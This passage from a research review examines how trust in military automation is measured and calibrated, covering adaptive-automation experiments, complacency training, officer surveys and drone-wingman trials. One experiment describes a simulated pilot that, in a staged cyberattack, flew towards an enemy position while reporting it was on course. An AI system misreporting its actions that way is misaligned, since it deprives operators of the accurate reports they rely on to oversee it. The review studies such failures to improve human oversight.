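The step from consent to veto moves the person from in the loop to on the loop, like the brigade's move from walk to run. It did not significantly improve accuracy, stress or workload. At the veto level, people corrected the fewest mislabelled targets and found fewer of the targets the drones had missed than at the manual level. Each mission had only two errors of each kind, so this evidence is weak, but it is consistent with the older experiments on fixed levels of automation.

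Trust ratings did not differ significantly between levels. However, the researchers had removed six people who were far from the average in their trust scores or in how often they took their own photographs, which weakens this finding.

These results favour keeping human approval when there is time for it, but the experiment did not test cases where waiting would make the action too late.

### The 2025 meta-analysis

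Johnson combines the results of 35 experiments on adaptive automation and reports benefits for performance, safety, workload and trust. The search covered two databases and several journals from January 2000 to August 2025 and returned 280 records. Johnson read about 50 papers in full and excluded about 15 because they had no human data or too few statistics.

The results use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two conditions in standard deviations. Positive values favour adaptive automation.

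| Outcome | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider, but not given in figures |

An effect size of 0.50 would mean that the average person using adaptive automation reports less workload than about 69% of people without it. That is a worthwhile benefit if the figure is right.

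There are several reasons to doubt Johnson's meta-analysis of 35 experiments. The paper doesn't list the experiments, and its 22 references include books and theoretical papers but omit two studies that Johnson cites as evidence on workload, so nobody could repeat the calculation. Johnson describes tests for disagreement between studies and for missing unfavourable results, but doesn't report what they found. The three confidence intervals also have exactly the same width, which would be a strange coincidence, since different sets of studies measured the outcomes.

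A bigger problem is that Johnson pools experiments that compared adaptive automation with static automation and experiments that compared it with manual work. In the 2009 experiment with the drone and the ground robot, the share of map changes that people noticed was 35 percentage points higher with adaptive automation than with manual work, but only 15 points higher than with static automation. Averaging such comparisons mixes the benefit of having automation with the benefit of varying it. Johnson also counts systems as adaptive when the user does the switching, although Bailey and colleagues found that switching can itself be a burden.

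An 11-page conference paper with these gaps can support the modest claim that published experiments find lower workload with adaptive automation more often than higher workload. It cannot establish how large the benefit is or which trigger is best, though Johnson reports that systems responding to a person's state did better than those responding to a drop in performance.

Only two of the 35 experiments in the paper tested whether people could still do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and static automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation. Johnson raises the idea of a system that gives less help as a person's skill improves. Graduated autonomy normally gives the machine more work as the staff gain experience, so a brigade may be at greater risk of losing skill than the people in these experiments.

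### Systems that respond to trust

The automatic systems in these experiments changed level in response to a timetable, brain activity, missed events or estimated workload. Researchers measured trust only afterwards, if at all, so the results provide little evidence about a leader who gives a tool more freedom as confidence grows. An overloaded officer may badly need help with route planning but have good reason to doubt the tool's routes. A system that responds only to workload would take over the planning anyway.

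Some researchers have designed systems that do respond to trust. Vogl and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Akash, McMahon, Reid and Jain on "human trust-based feedback control", in which the automation varies its transparency, meaning how much it reveals about itself. Revealing more when a person seems too trusting or too wary could help to calibrate trust, but it does not test whether raising the machine's autonomy along with trust improves the team's results.

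Changing the level of automation during a task may affect trust. Johnson describes an experiment by de Visser and Parasuraman in which people came to trust a robotic aid more when it helped only at busy moments than when it was always on. If a programme also raised autonomy in response to trust, well-timed help could lead it to give a tool more autonomy even though the tool's error rate had not changed.

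Vogl and colleagues suggest that future systems could track trust through eye movements. If an operator kept looking at a task the software was doing, the system would treat this as a loss of trust and change the timing of handoffs or the amount of explanation. This might work well for spotting distrust, but it would be dangerous to raise autonomy on the same evidence, because an officer who rightly trusts the tool's routes and one who has carelessly stopped checking them would both look elsewhere. Only a further test, such as planted errors, could tell them apart.

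## Experiments on training people to trust machines to the right degree

An instructor can plant an error in a tool's plan to see whether an officer is still checking the tool's work. If she approves the plan and the instructor points out the error, she may check the next plan differently. Several experiments suggest that letting people see a machine fail can reduce complacency and automation bias, although *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* raises doubts about training.

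*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes three ways feedback can fail to calibrate trust and reliance. People may not change their stated beliefs about the machine, may change them too little, or may change them but rely on the machine as much as before. An experiment that measures only trust would miss the third failure.

### Hearing about failures and seeing them

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Some of them saw the software fail during training, while the others were only told that it could. Participants could look up the information needed to verify the software's advice, and the researchers measured complacency by how much of it they looked up. People who had seen failures were significantly less complacent, but the training did not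 eliminate complacency. When the software later gave false advice, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least.

The benefit may also be limited to the kind of failure people have seen. In a 2006 paper, the same three researchers reported that people who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the system's readings any more often when the software reported no fault.

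Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested the opposite case, in which the software failed to raise an alarm. They analysed data from 23 engineering students who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. All the students first practised finding faults by hand, and were told that the software could fail and that they should check it. The software then caught all ten faults in training for half of the students. For the other half, it missed two, and the experimenter told those students how well they had detected the faults.

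In the 100-minute test that followed, the software handled most faults correctly but gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Only heard that the software could fail | Also saw it miss two faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings looked up per minute when the software reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
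| Students who overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the difference on the first missed alarm is too large to put down to chance. A warning alone did very little, but after one real miss, the students who had only heard the warning did almost as well as the others. A brigade staff that learned the same way would learn from a real mistake, perhaps in combat.

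Seeing missed alarms did not protect students from following the wrong diagnosis. Those who noticed it was wrong had looked up 89% of the readings needed to verify earlier diagnoses, while those who followed it had looked up 49%.

Instructors who plant only bad routes in a tool's drafts may train officers who check routes well but do not notice when the tool fails to report that an enemy unit has moved. To teach officers to notice missing reports, instructors would also need to suppress some of the tool's alerts. A staff that has learned to catch one kind of error should not move up a stage on functions that fail in other ways.

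More recent but weaker evidence suggests that warnings have little effect. *CRiDiT* (2026) presents a test system that tracks an AI tool's reliability alongside the user's trust in it. Users left their trust unchanged on 16 of the 25 occasions when the tool got worse, and a standing warning had almost no observable effect. An experimenter chose when to give users further prompts instead of assigning the prompts at random, so the results cannot show how well they worked.

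### How long the lesson lasts

If people stop checking once a machine has worked well for a while, instructors will have to keep repeating the lesson. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested whether they do, using 88 engineering students and a newer version of the spacecraft simulation. To take part, the students had to pass a test of diagnosing faults by hand. The machine then gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Within each half, some students saw five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and others saw 20.

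Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure (20%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (5%). The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference, with six errors after five correct diagnoses and five errors after 20. This is encouraging, but the longer sessions lasted only two hours, and a planning tool might work well for months between failures.

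Among students in the longer sessions, trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But their checking stayed nearly perfect throughout, and they looked up 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for students who had not seen a failure. An instructor who went by the trust ratings would have wrongly concluded that the lesson had worn off.

Careful checking also did not always work. Five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to reject it. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what they had seen, four of the five could not recall it correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four had similar trouble.

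An instructor could copy the researchers by asking an officer, just after she approves a route, how much weight the bridge can carry. Training should also not reward people just for opening the right screens, because that could teach them to open the screens without paying attention to what they show.

### Training drone crews to work with an artificial pilot

In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (2021), Johnson, Demir and colleagues trained 30 teams of three to fly a simulated drone and photograph targets. In each team, one participant planned the route and another took the photographs. Both believed the third member, the pilot, was a computer program, but it was a researcher in another room who followed a script and communicated by text.

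To photograph a target, the navigator had to tell the pilot where it was and what limits applied to speed and height. The photographer and pilot then agreed on settings for the camera and the aircraft, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good. Each team had half an hour of slides and a 40-minute practice mission. Ten teams received each of three kinds of training:

- Control training covered the basic tasks.
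- Coordination training added practice in sharing information promptly. During the practice mission, the pilot waited 20 seconds instead of 60 before sending or asking for information.
- Calibration training added a warning that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes, and that people had to be persistent with it. During the practice mission, the pilot was slow to respond, and a researcher told the participants to send the message again because the pilot might be malfunctioning.

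The teams then flew five 40-minute missions. Nothing went wrong in the first, but each of the others included two failures. Some were failures of the pilot, which misunderstood messages, applied the wrong speed and height, or, in a simulated cyberattack, flew towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course. Others were equipment failures, such as the photographer's flight data disappearing or the screens losing power. Johnson and colleagues expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with the pilot's failures.

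| Outcome | Coordination training, compared with control | Calibration training, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming the pilot's failures | Better | No better |
| Overcoming equipment failures | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Photographing targets efficiently | Better | No significant difference |
| Sharing information before anyone asked | More often | No significant difference |
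| Agreeing with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No significant difference | Higher |
| Longer trust questionnaire | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Neither prediction held. Coordination training helped teams handle the pilot's failures but not the equipment failures. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the pilot's failures mostly required people to keep sending accurate information, which these teams had practised. In their account, equipment failures required teams to find a new way of working, such as passing messages through a different teammate, which no team had practised.

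Teams with calibration training trusted the pilot about as much after the fifth mission as after the first, even though it had failed several times in between. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the training prepared people for failures. But they did not compare participants' trust with the pilot's actual reliability, so the answers cannot show that the trust was calibrated. They report a significant difference in trust between groups only after the last mission, although training that lowers expectations should also affect trust after the first.

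The results are a reason not to use trust to decide when a team is ready for more autonomy. Teams with calibration training ended up trusting the pilot most but handled its failures no better than the control teams. The teams that handled the failures better than the control teams trusted the pilot less than the calibration-trained teams did.

Calibrated trust also had little chance to help in this task because only the pilot could steer the drone. When the pilot failed, participants could keep trying to communicate with it or give up. A brigade staff can reject a tool's draft and write its own, so knowing when to distrust the tool may matter much more there. With only ten teams in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit.

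### Accuracy figures, money at risk and team-building

*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) summarises a set of experiments, funded by the U.S. Air Force, on what changes people's trust in machines. In the first, 161 students supervised four simulated drones that labelled vehicles as friendly or enemy, and could look at a photograph before accepting each label. For some students, all four drones were always right, while for others, one drone was right only 70% of the time.

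Students who received no information about the drones' accuracy trusted the bad drone and the three good ones about equally. Others learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and got feedback after every answer. Their trust matched the drones' reliability much better, but Shaw concludes that this did not lead to better performance. These students received both the accuracy figures and the feedback, so the experiment cannot show which one improved the match.

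The uninformed students seem less discerning than the students in the spacecraft simulation, whose experience of missed alarms did not affect how they checked diagnoses, possibly because all four drones did the same job, while alarms and diagnoses are different functions. A unit with several identical drones may therefore need a separate accuracy figure for each one, especially if one has a damaged sensor.

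Another experiment tested whether people rely on a machine differently when they have more to lose. Thirty participants each defended one zone against simulated enemy aircraft while an automated teammate defended another. They started with $50 and lost either $10 or $40 if they scored below a set standard. Those who could lose $40 intervened in the machine's zone more often. They also let fewer enemies through overall, but did not score significantly higher.

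Shaw suggests that people under high risk may rely on a machine too little and give themselves unnecessary work. An enemy in the machine's zone was worth fewer points if the participant destroyed it than if the machine did. But more enemies got through the machine's zone than through the participant's own, so some of the interventions were probably justified. For an army that cares more about stopping aircraft than about points, the participants under high risk may have had the better strategy.

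Either way, the experiment suggests that higher stakes make people step in more, although losing $40 in a seven-minute game is a poor substitute for the risks of combat.

Shaw also describes two experiments on whether people work better with a machine they regard as a teammate. In the first, 60 participants defended ships from missiles with a partner they believed was either a person or a machine. Those told that the partner was a teammate reported more trust than those told it was a tool, but they performed no better. In the second, another 60 participants either set goals and clarified roles with their partner beforehand or played a cooperative video game with it. Those who set goals and clarified roles reported more trust and scored higher.

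Shaw attributes the higher scores to a better social relationship. People who agree on goals and roles also know who is responsible for what, which could raise scores even if their trust stayed the same. Neither experiment made the partner more reliable, so the extra trust was not necessarily better calibrated. A staff might still benefit from deciding before an exercise which parts of a plan the tool will draft and which officer will check each one.

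### Marines who trained their own robot

Soldiers might judge a robot better if they had taught it how to behave. *This is my robot* (Yurkovich, McGuire and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such teaching would increase trust among 40 infantry Marines at Camp Lejeune in North Carolina. The Marines controlled a virtual ground robot in a computer game. One group believed they were training the robot's behaviour through repeated tasks, while the other learned what a ready-made robot could do.

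A real robot then searched a courtyard and a building while each Marine counted blocks on a screen, a task that stood in for a squad leader's other duties. The Marines could check the robot's camera feed as often as they liked. A hidden researcher drove the robot, though the Marines thought it was acting by itself. For Marines who had "trained" the robot, the researcher imitated how they had played the game.

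| | Believed they had trained the robot | Learned about a ready-made robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose autonomous mode over remote control | 12 of 19 (63%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| Trust questionnaire, out of 7 | 4.79 | 4.96 |
| Average number of glances at the robot's camera | 37.2 | 36.6 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Marines who believed they were training the robot spent about 28% longer in the game, a statistically significant difference. Yurkovich and colleagues think that this, together with the first row of the table, may mean that users prefer robots they can train, but they found no sign of a difference in trust.

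Bad weather ended the experiment early, so it may have been too small to detect a difference. The researchers had also wanted to show the Marines a replay of what the robot had supposedly learned before it entered the building, but they lacked the resources. Marines who chose remote control heard that it was broken, which may have lowered their trust in the robot.

The researchers counted fewer glances at the camera as a sign of trust. But they report no robot errors for the Marines to catch, so even a clear increase in trust would not have shown that the training produced justified trust, which a graduated programme needs.

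More familiarity with AI does not always help either. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) reports that beginners tend to avoid or reject AI, people with moderate knowledge have the best calibrated trust, and very experienced users may rely on it too much. In one study it describes, general digital skills increased trust in medical AI, while knowledge of AI reduced it. The paper concludes that specific understanding matters more than exposure. The spacecraft experiments only partly support this, because the students who were only told that the software could fail still missed the first fault. They might have done better with a more specific warning, such as which faults the software tended to miss.

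### Whether anyone has tested staged autonomy

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to either a programme that raises a machine's autonomy in stages or one that does not. In the training experiments described here, the machine's autonomy did not rise as people became better at judging the machine. Their results support parts of a staged programme, such as showing people the machine's failures, but are not evidence for raising autonomy in stages.

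*Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024) comes close to testing a staged programme, in which people move up to higher robot autonomy only once they have shown that they are ready. In this University of Melbourne experiment, 24 people guided a robot along a path while sharing control with it. Half started with low robot autonomy and moved to high, and the other half did the reverse, so that the order would not distort the comparison of the two levels. Everyone changed level on a fixed schedule, whether or not they were ready.

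A direct test could compare three groups of staffs using the same planning tool. The first group would move up a level of autonomy only after catching enough planted errors, the second would move up on fixed dates, and the third would use the highest permitted level from the first day. All three would finish with the same exercise, which would contain kinds of errors they had not seen before. Comparing the first two groups would show whether it helps to wait until people are ready, and comparing the last two would show whether it helps to start at a low level.

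The groups would need equal practice time and the same planted errors during training. Otherwise the staged group might do better only because it had seen more failures. Showing staffs failures is the part of the programme that already has some support, and an army could do that without any stages.

Such a test would need more staffs than most of these experiments had teams. Suppose staffs without stages catch 60% of planted errors in the final exercise, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 80%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives about 80 independent results per group. Each staff could face 20 planted errors, but results from the same staff are not independent, because some staffs are better than others. Each group would need about 12 staffs if the correlation between results within a staff is 0.1, and about 27 if it is 0.3.

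Three groups would therefore need between 36 and 81 staffs. That is too many for a single brigade, but an army could collect the results over several years of exercises if the tool stayed the same. If developers updated the tool every few months, the researchers would have to run all three groups at the same time so that every group used the same versions.

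## Surveys and other measures of trust

If a programme raises a machine's autonomy as a leader's trust grows, someone has to measure that trust. Researchers ask people how much they trust a machine, watch how they use it, or record signals from their bodies. These methods often give different results, and none of them alone shows whether the machine deserves the trust.

### Questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals

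People filling in the Trust Perception Scale for human-robot interaction, a standard questionnaire, rate a machine they have just used from 0 to 100 on items such as how dependable, reliable, responsive, predictable and consistent it was. Other questionnaires cover AI in general. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked people how far they agreed with seven statements, including "I find artificial intelligence sinister" and "Artificial intelligence is exciting". An officer could find AI exciting and still doubt the routes her planning tool suggests, so a programme needs questions about the particular tool, preferably about each of its functions.

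Researchers measure behaviour by counting how often people override the machine, take manual control or look up the data behind its advice. These counts don't depend on people describing themselves accurately, but they measure reliance, which can differ from trust.

The main bodily signals are heart rate, heart-rate variability (how much the time between beats varies) and skin conductance, which rises when people are aroused or anxious. Sensors can record them continuously without interrupting anyone. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, an Army Research Laboratory report, Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020) reason that people who trust a machine should be calm, with a low heart rate, low skin conductance and high heart-rate variability. These signals are harder to interpret in combat, where soldiers have many other reasons to be stressed.

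### How well the measures agree

Schaefer and colleagues tried all three kinds of measure on 24 West Point cadets, who operated a simulated armed robotic vehicle in pairs. One cadet drove and the other aimed and fired, while a retired Army gunnery expert played their commander. After practising, each pair completed two exercises of five engagements.

The bodily signals did not fit the theory. Heart rate and skin conductance rose above resting levels, which should indicate low trust, but heart-rate variability also rose, which should indicate high trust. The researchers attribute the first two changes to alertness and the third to the cadets becoming familiar with each other. These explanations are possible, but the experiment did not test them.

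The researchers also trained software to detect from wristband data whether a cadet was engaging a target. The best version used the gunner's wrist movements, not heart rate or skin conductance, and was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If these sensors can barely detect that someone is shooting, they are unlikely to detect something as subtle as trust.

Video of the cadets' faces was no more informative. The researchers compared seven facial expressions with seven measures of mood, for two roles in two exercises. About ten of these 196 comparisons would be statistically significant by chance alone, and the researchers report seven. In one of those seven, drivers whose faces showed more disgust said they were in a better mood.

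In the second exercise, crews that hit their targets faster reported more trust in the weapon's automation on the questionnaire (a correlation of 0.63 between speed and trust, in only 12 crews). Schaefer and colleagues suggest that success produced the trust. If so, a high rating may partly reflect the cadets' shooting skill, and a commander with a skilled staff might likewise credit the planning tool for the staff's work.

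They recommend combining several measures because each captures something different. But when measures disagree, some may not reflect trust at all, and combining them would not solve that.

Scielzo and Lin (2025) compared measures more directly in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, a study at CAE, a maker of training simulators. Their 28 participants, half of them experienced military pilots, flew an F-16 simulator and directed four drones against enemy air defences. In each mission, software gave its confidence that each of five radar signals came from a real target and not a decoy. Participants could follow the software or look up each drone's readings.

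During the flight, participants entered a trust rating from 1 to 5 on a tablet, which blinked after 45 seconds to prompt them. After each mission, they completed the Trust Perception Scale. The answers to its positive items overlapped so much that Scielzo and Lin merged them into a single score.

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| In-flight rating and questionnaire | 0.59 |
| Questionnaire and how often people followed the software | 0.48 |
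| Questionnaire and how accurately people identified targets | 0.41 |
| In-flight rating and either kind of performance | Positive, but not statistically significant |

A correlation of 0.48 means that questionnaire scores account for about 23% of the variation in how often people followed the software, so the scores are only a rough guide to what a person will do. Scielzo and Lin also link the in-flight rating to performance in their discussion, but their results do not support this.

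The correlations between trust and performance do not show that trust helped anyone identify targets, because each one pools missions in which the software was mostly right with missions in which it was mostly wrong. Software that is mostly wrong lowers trust and causes people to misidentify targets, so trust and accuracy would fall together even if neither affected the other.

The in-flight rating did vary with the quality of the software, averaging 3.8 in the better missions and 2.4 in the worse ones. Participants also seem to have judged the software early. When it was right about the first three signals and wrong about the last two, their average trust was not significantly lower than when it was right throughout. This is weak evidence, because an average for the whole mission doesn't show how trust changed during it, and the paper's design table and results section are inconsistent about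 how the software behaved in two of the missions. If first impressions last, a commander's rating could stay high after a tool has begun to fail.

The metal cockpit interfered with the wristbands, and Scielzo and Lin had usable heart data only for pilots. Heart rates differed slightly, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, around the moments when pilots learned whether they had judged a signal correctly. Learning the result could also change a pilot's heart rate without affecting trust.

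The Pentagon has treated measuring trust as an unsolved problem, and in 2023 it and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation to work on better methods. Meanwhile, a brigade could still use a short questionnaire alongside planted errors. If an officer reports more trust in the tool's routes while catching fewer bad ones, the instructor knows to discuss this with her.

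### What officers say they trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the U.S. Army War College, ran two survey experiments with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whose ranks the military will draw future generals and admirals. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes the experiment that varied the level of decision and the type of oversight. Officers read about AI used for either tactical decisions on the battlefield or strategic decisions about the whole war, with either people or machines overseeing it. A baseline group read a scenario that specified neither the level of decision nor the type of oversight.

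Officers trusted AI least when it made strategic decisions under machine oversight, with trust 18.8% below the baseline group's. When humans oversaw the AI's strategic decisions, trust was still 10.5% below the baseline.

Officers supported tactical AI under machine oversight more than any of the other three uses, but they supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they expect it to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it, and may feel obliged to accept it. In a graduated programme, therefore, a commander's decision to give a tool more freedom does not prove that the commander trusts it.

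The other experiment, which *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports in full, tested nine features of a military AI system at once. Nearly 100 officers took part, according to Lushenko's earlier article for the Modern War Institute. Each read nine descriptions of a new technology that U.S. Army forces use in a large war against an equal opponent, and rated their trust in it. The features varied at random, which let Lushenko estimate each feature's effect separately.

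On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' trust averaged 0.68 when a person and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control. Trust rose from 0.59 for moderately precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise. Full autonomy lowered trust further when the system carried out strikes. Both American and international regulation raised trust. Whether China or an ally used the same technology made no clear difference.

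Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust was 0.31 lower at the highest number of deaths than at the lowest. One officer would tolerate civilian deaths only if the system spared at least as many American troops. Answers like this suggest that the ratings mix judgements about whether a system will work as expected with judgements about whether anyone should use it. Only the first kind should affect how closely a staff checks the system's output, though both matter to an army.

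Lushenko presents the second experiment as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but the scenario described a technology that military forces use in battle, not one that advises leaders on whether to escalate or end a war. Lushenko argues that attitudes probably carry over from one level of decision to another, but in the first experiment, trust and support varied with the level. The first experiment is therefore the better guide to how the level of decision affects trust and support.

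In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 students in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. They trusted military AI more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept a less accurate system if it contributed a lot to the mission. If junior officers share these views, the people in a brigade who check a tool's plans could be more trusting than the commander who relies on their checks.

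Israeli personnel were wary of AI in a more realistic setting. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reprints the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which describes two experiments with 2,015 military personnel and a close copy of a real AI targeting system. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, summarises the work in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants approved strikes less readily when the information came from AI rather than human intelligence officers, especially when many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference.

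Shereshevsky concludes that there was no sign of automation bias, and warns against relying too much on a single study. The comparison shows that participants were more cautious about AI than about human analysts, but they could still have approved too many bad strikes based on either. The fuller information made people more willing to approve AI-based strikes but did not necessarily improve their decisions.

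### Whether a little knowledge leads to over-reliance

Horowitz and Kahn suspected that a little knowledge of AI might lead people to use it less sensibly, although armies often hope that teaching officers about AI will have the opposite effect. The two researchers surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, using the aircraft-identification task that Kahn and colleagues later gave to West Point cadets.

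Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining their answers to two quiz questions, how much they had heard about AI, and their experience with programming and AI applications. The table shows the statistical model's predictions of how often people would change their answer after advice from an AI.

| Type of background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
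| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

They interpret the pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this view, people with no background in AI avoid it, those with some background rely on it too much, and those with a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

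The results only partly support this. Changing an answer is not over-reliance if the advice is right, and the percentages include people who corrected their own mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn did check whether changes were improvements among people who had done badly during practice. The share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. That suggests that a strong background helps, but not that people with a little background made more mistakes than people with none.

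The fall at the high end is also smaller than the combined figure of 16% suggests. Horowitz and Kahn's coefficients give that figure for a score of about 1, but nobody scored above 0.86. At 0.86, the same formula gives about 19%, roughly the same as for people with no background. The formula also puts the peak at about 0.42, but three-quarters of people scored below about 0.31, so for most people more background went with more willingness to follow AI. The simple averages peak earlier, at around 0.22, so it is unclear how much knowledge counts as "a little". The figure for the highest knowledge score is especially uncertain, because only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

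A short course on AI could make officers more willing to accept a tool's advice without making them better at judging it. An army could test for this by planting errors in the tool's advice and comparing how many the officers catch before and after the course.

### Stated trust and conduct under pressure

Kahn and colleagues' comparison of the West Point cadets with the public tests more directly whether stated trust predicts behaviour. The two groups had almost the same average trust in AI (0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public, on a scale from 0 to 1), but the cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often. Across both groups, neither stated trust nor background in AI significantly predicted whether people would follow wrong advice.

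The public and the cadets differed much more on whether AI is more accurate than humans than they did on the overall score. More of the public agreed than disagreed, by 27 percentage points, while more cadets disagreed than agreed, by 7 points. A programme might learn more from asking officers how often they expect a tool to be right than from asking how much they trust it, because instructors can compare that estimate with the tool's record.

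Stated trust has some value as a measure. In the nine-country experiment, people with above-average trust in AI were more likely to change their answer if they read that the AI had been through extensive testing. The description mattered less to people with less trust. Lushenko's officers also answered consistently, with ratings that agreed 87% of the time when they saw the same scenario twice. But consistent answers can still be poor predictors of what officers will do in a crisis, and Lushenko notes that the survey did not recreate lack of sleep or anxiety.

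Pressure can make people trust a machine too much or too little. A tired officer may approve a plan she would normally question, and a frightened one may reject good information. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

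Realistic simulations can get closer to such conditions than surveys can, and they can show when someone ignores a decision aid, which a survey about trust would not. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices* describes experiments that recorded people's choices about using lethal force with an AI aid. It reports that people may not always take the aid's information into account, although most researchers in the field assume that they do.

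Surveys are more useful for finding out what officers will accept. If an army learns that its officers distrust fully autonomous strikes, it can deal with their objections before it buys the system.

Ratings also become less honest once they have consequences. Lushenko notes that people may express trust partly because others expect it, and that leaders set those expectations. If high ratings let a tool move to the run stage, staff who know their commander wants faster decisions have a reason to rate it highly. Anonymous ratings would reduce this pressure, but instructors could not then compare an officer's rating with the number of planted errors she catches.

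## Military trials and wargames

Military trials come closer than surveys to the conditions in which a leader would rely on a machine. Crews fly real aircraft, fire live ammunition or plan under time pressure. But armed forces run these trials mainly to develop equipment, so the software often changes while people are still learning to use it, and few trials have a comparison group. Better results may therefore come from a more capable machine, more skilled users, or both.

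### Drone wingmen at Eglin

The clearest case of staged autonomy is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft that the U.S. Air Force is developing. These uncrewed jets fly alongside crewed fighters and carry out a pilot's broad commands. For example, a pilot might tell two of them to intercept an approaching aircraft and leave them to work out the turns and speeds.

A test squadron at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida is testing graduated autonomy with two XQ-58 jet drones. AI software first flew an XQ-58 there in July 2023, in a three-hour flight described in the U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*. Major Trent McMullen, an F-15 pilot with the squadron, told a 2026 aviation conference that the team had followed a crawl-walk-run progression (Aerospace America, 2026).

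The early flights covered basic navigation and safety checks. The team then flew one-against-one intercepts, with the aircraft too far apart to see each other. Some of the software followed rules written by people, and some had learned by trial and error through deep reinforcement learning. Most recently, an F-15E and an F-16 worked with two of the drones in a two-against-two scenario. Hodges (2025) writes in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* that each pilot controlled two drones, which would require four drones unless the pilots took turns.

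Even in the advanced flights, when the drones took on harder flying, the software had to request permission before taking a simulated shot. Speakers at the conference attributed this limit to Directive 3000.09, although the directive does not require a human in the loop.

Eglin's stages describe what the machine can do but give little evidence of whether pilots came to trust it. McMullen treats trust as something the Air Force still has to build. He wants pilots to be able to ask the software after a mission why it made its decisions, as they ask each other in a debrief.

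The flight with two crewed fighters was meant mainly to study the pilots' workload and situation awareness while they managed the drones and flew their own aircraft. The team drew advice from it on how cockpit displays should show the drones' current and planned actions. The public accounts give no scores for workload or awareness. To learn whether the drones made the pilots' work easier, the team would have to compare these flights with flights by the same pilots without drones, or with drones that needed more instructions.

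The flights also can't show that the gradual order produced better teams than starting with the hardest scenario would have. The squadron still had good reason to test navigation before combat, whatever the effect on trust, because a drone that can't stay in its own airspace could hit another aircraft.

### Software as a student pilot

The Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, works out how combat squadrons should use the new drones. Its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, said on an Air & Space Forces Association panel that the unit treats the drones' software much like a student pilot (*Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force*, AFA transcript, 2026). The unit first checks that the software can fly, stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft, then adds harder tasks as its confidence builds.

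This is closer to graduated autonomy than Eglin's sequence is, because the decision to give the software more to do depends partly on people's confidence in it. The unit needs tests that the software can fail however much people trust it, just as a student pilot can fail a test flight however much the instructor likes the student. Otherwise, the unit could mistake its familiarity with the software for the software's competence.

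Software also differs from a student in that its developers can replace it overnight. Aerospace America reports that in February 2026, Anduril's Fury drone flew a set of test tasks under Shield AI's software, then repeated them under Anduril's own software during the same flight. Pilots who had come to trust the first program would have had no reason to extend that trust to the second, even though the aircraft was the same.

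Jensen hopes the unit will one day be able to report a fault after a flight and receive corrected software the next morning. That would improve the software quickly but leave very little evidence about any one version. For example, three flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

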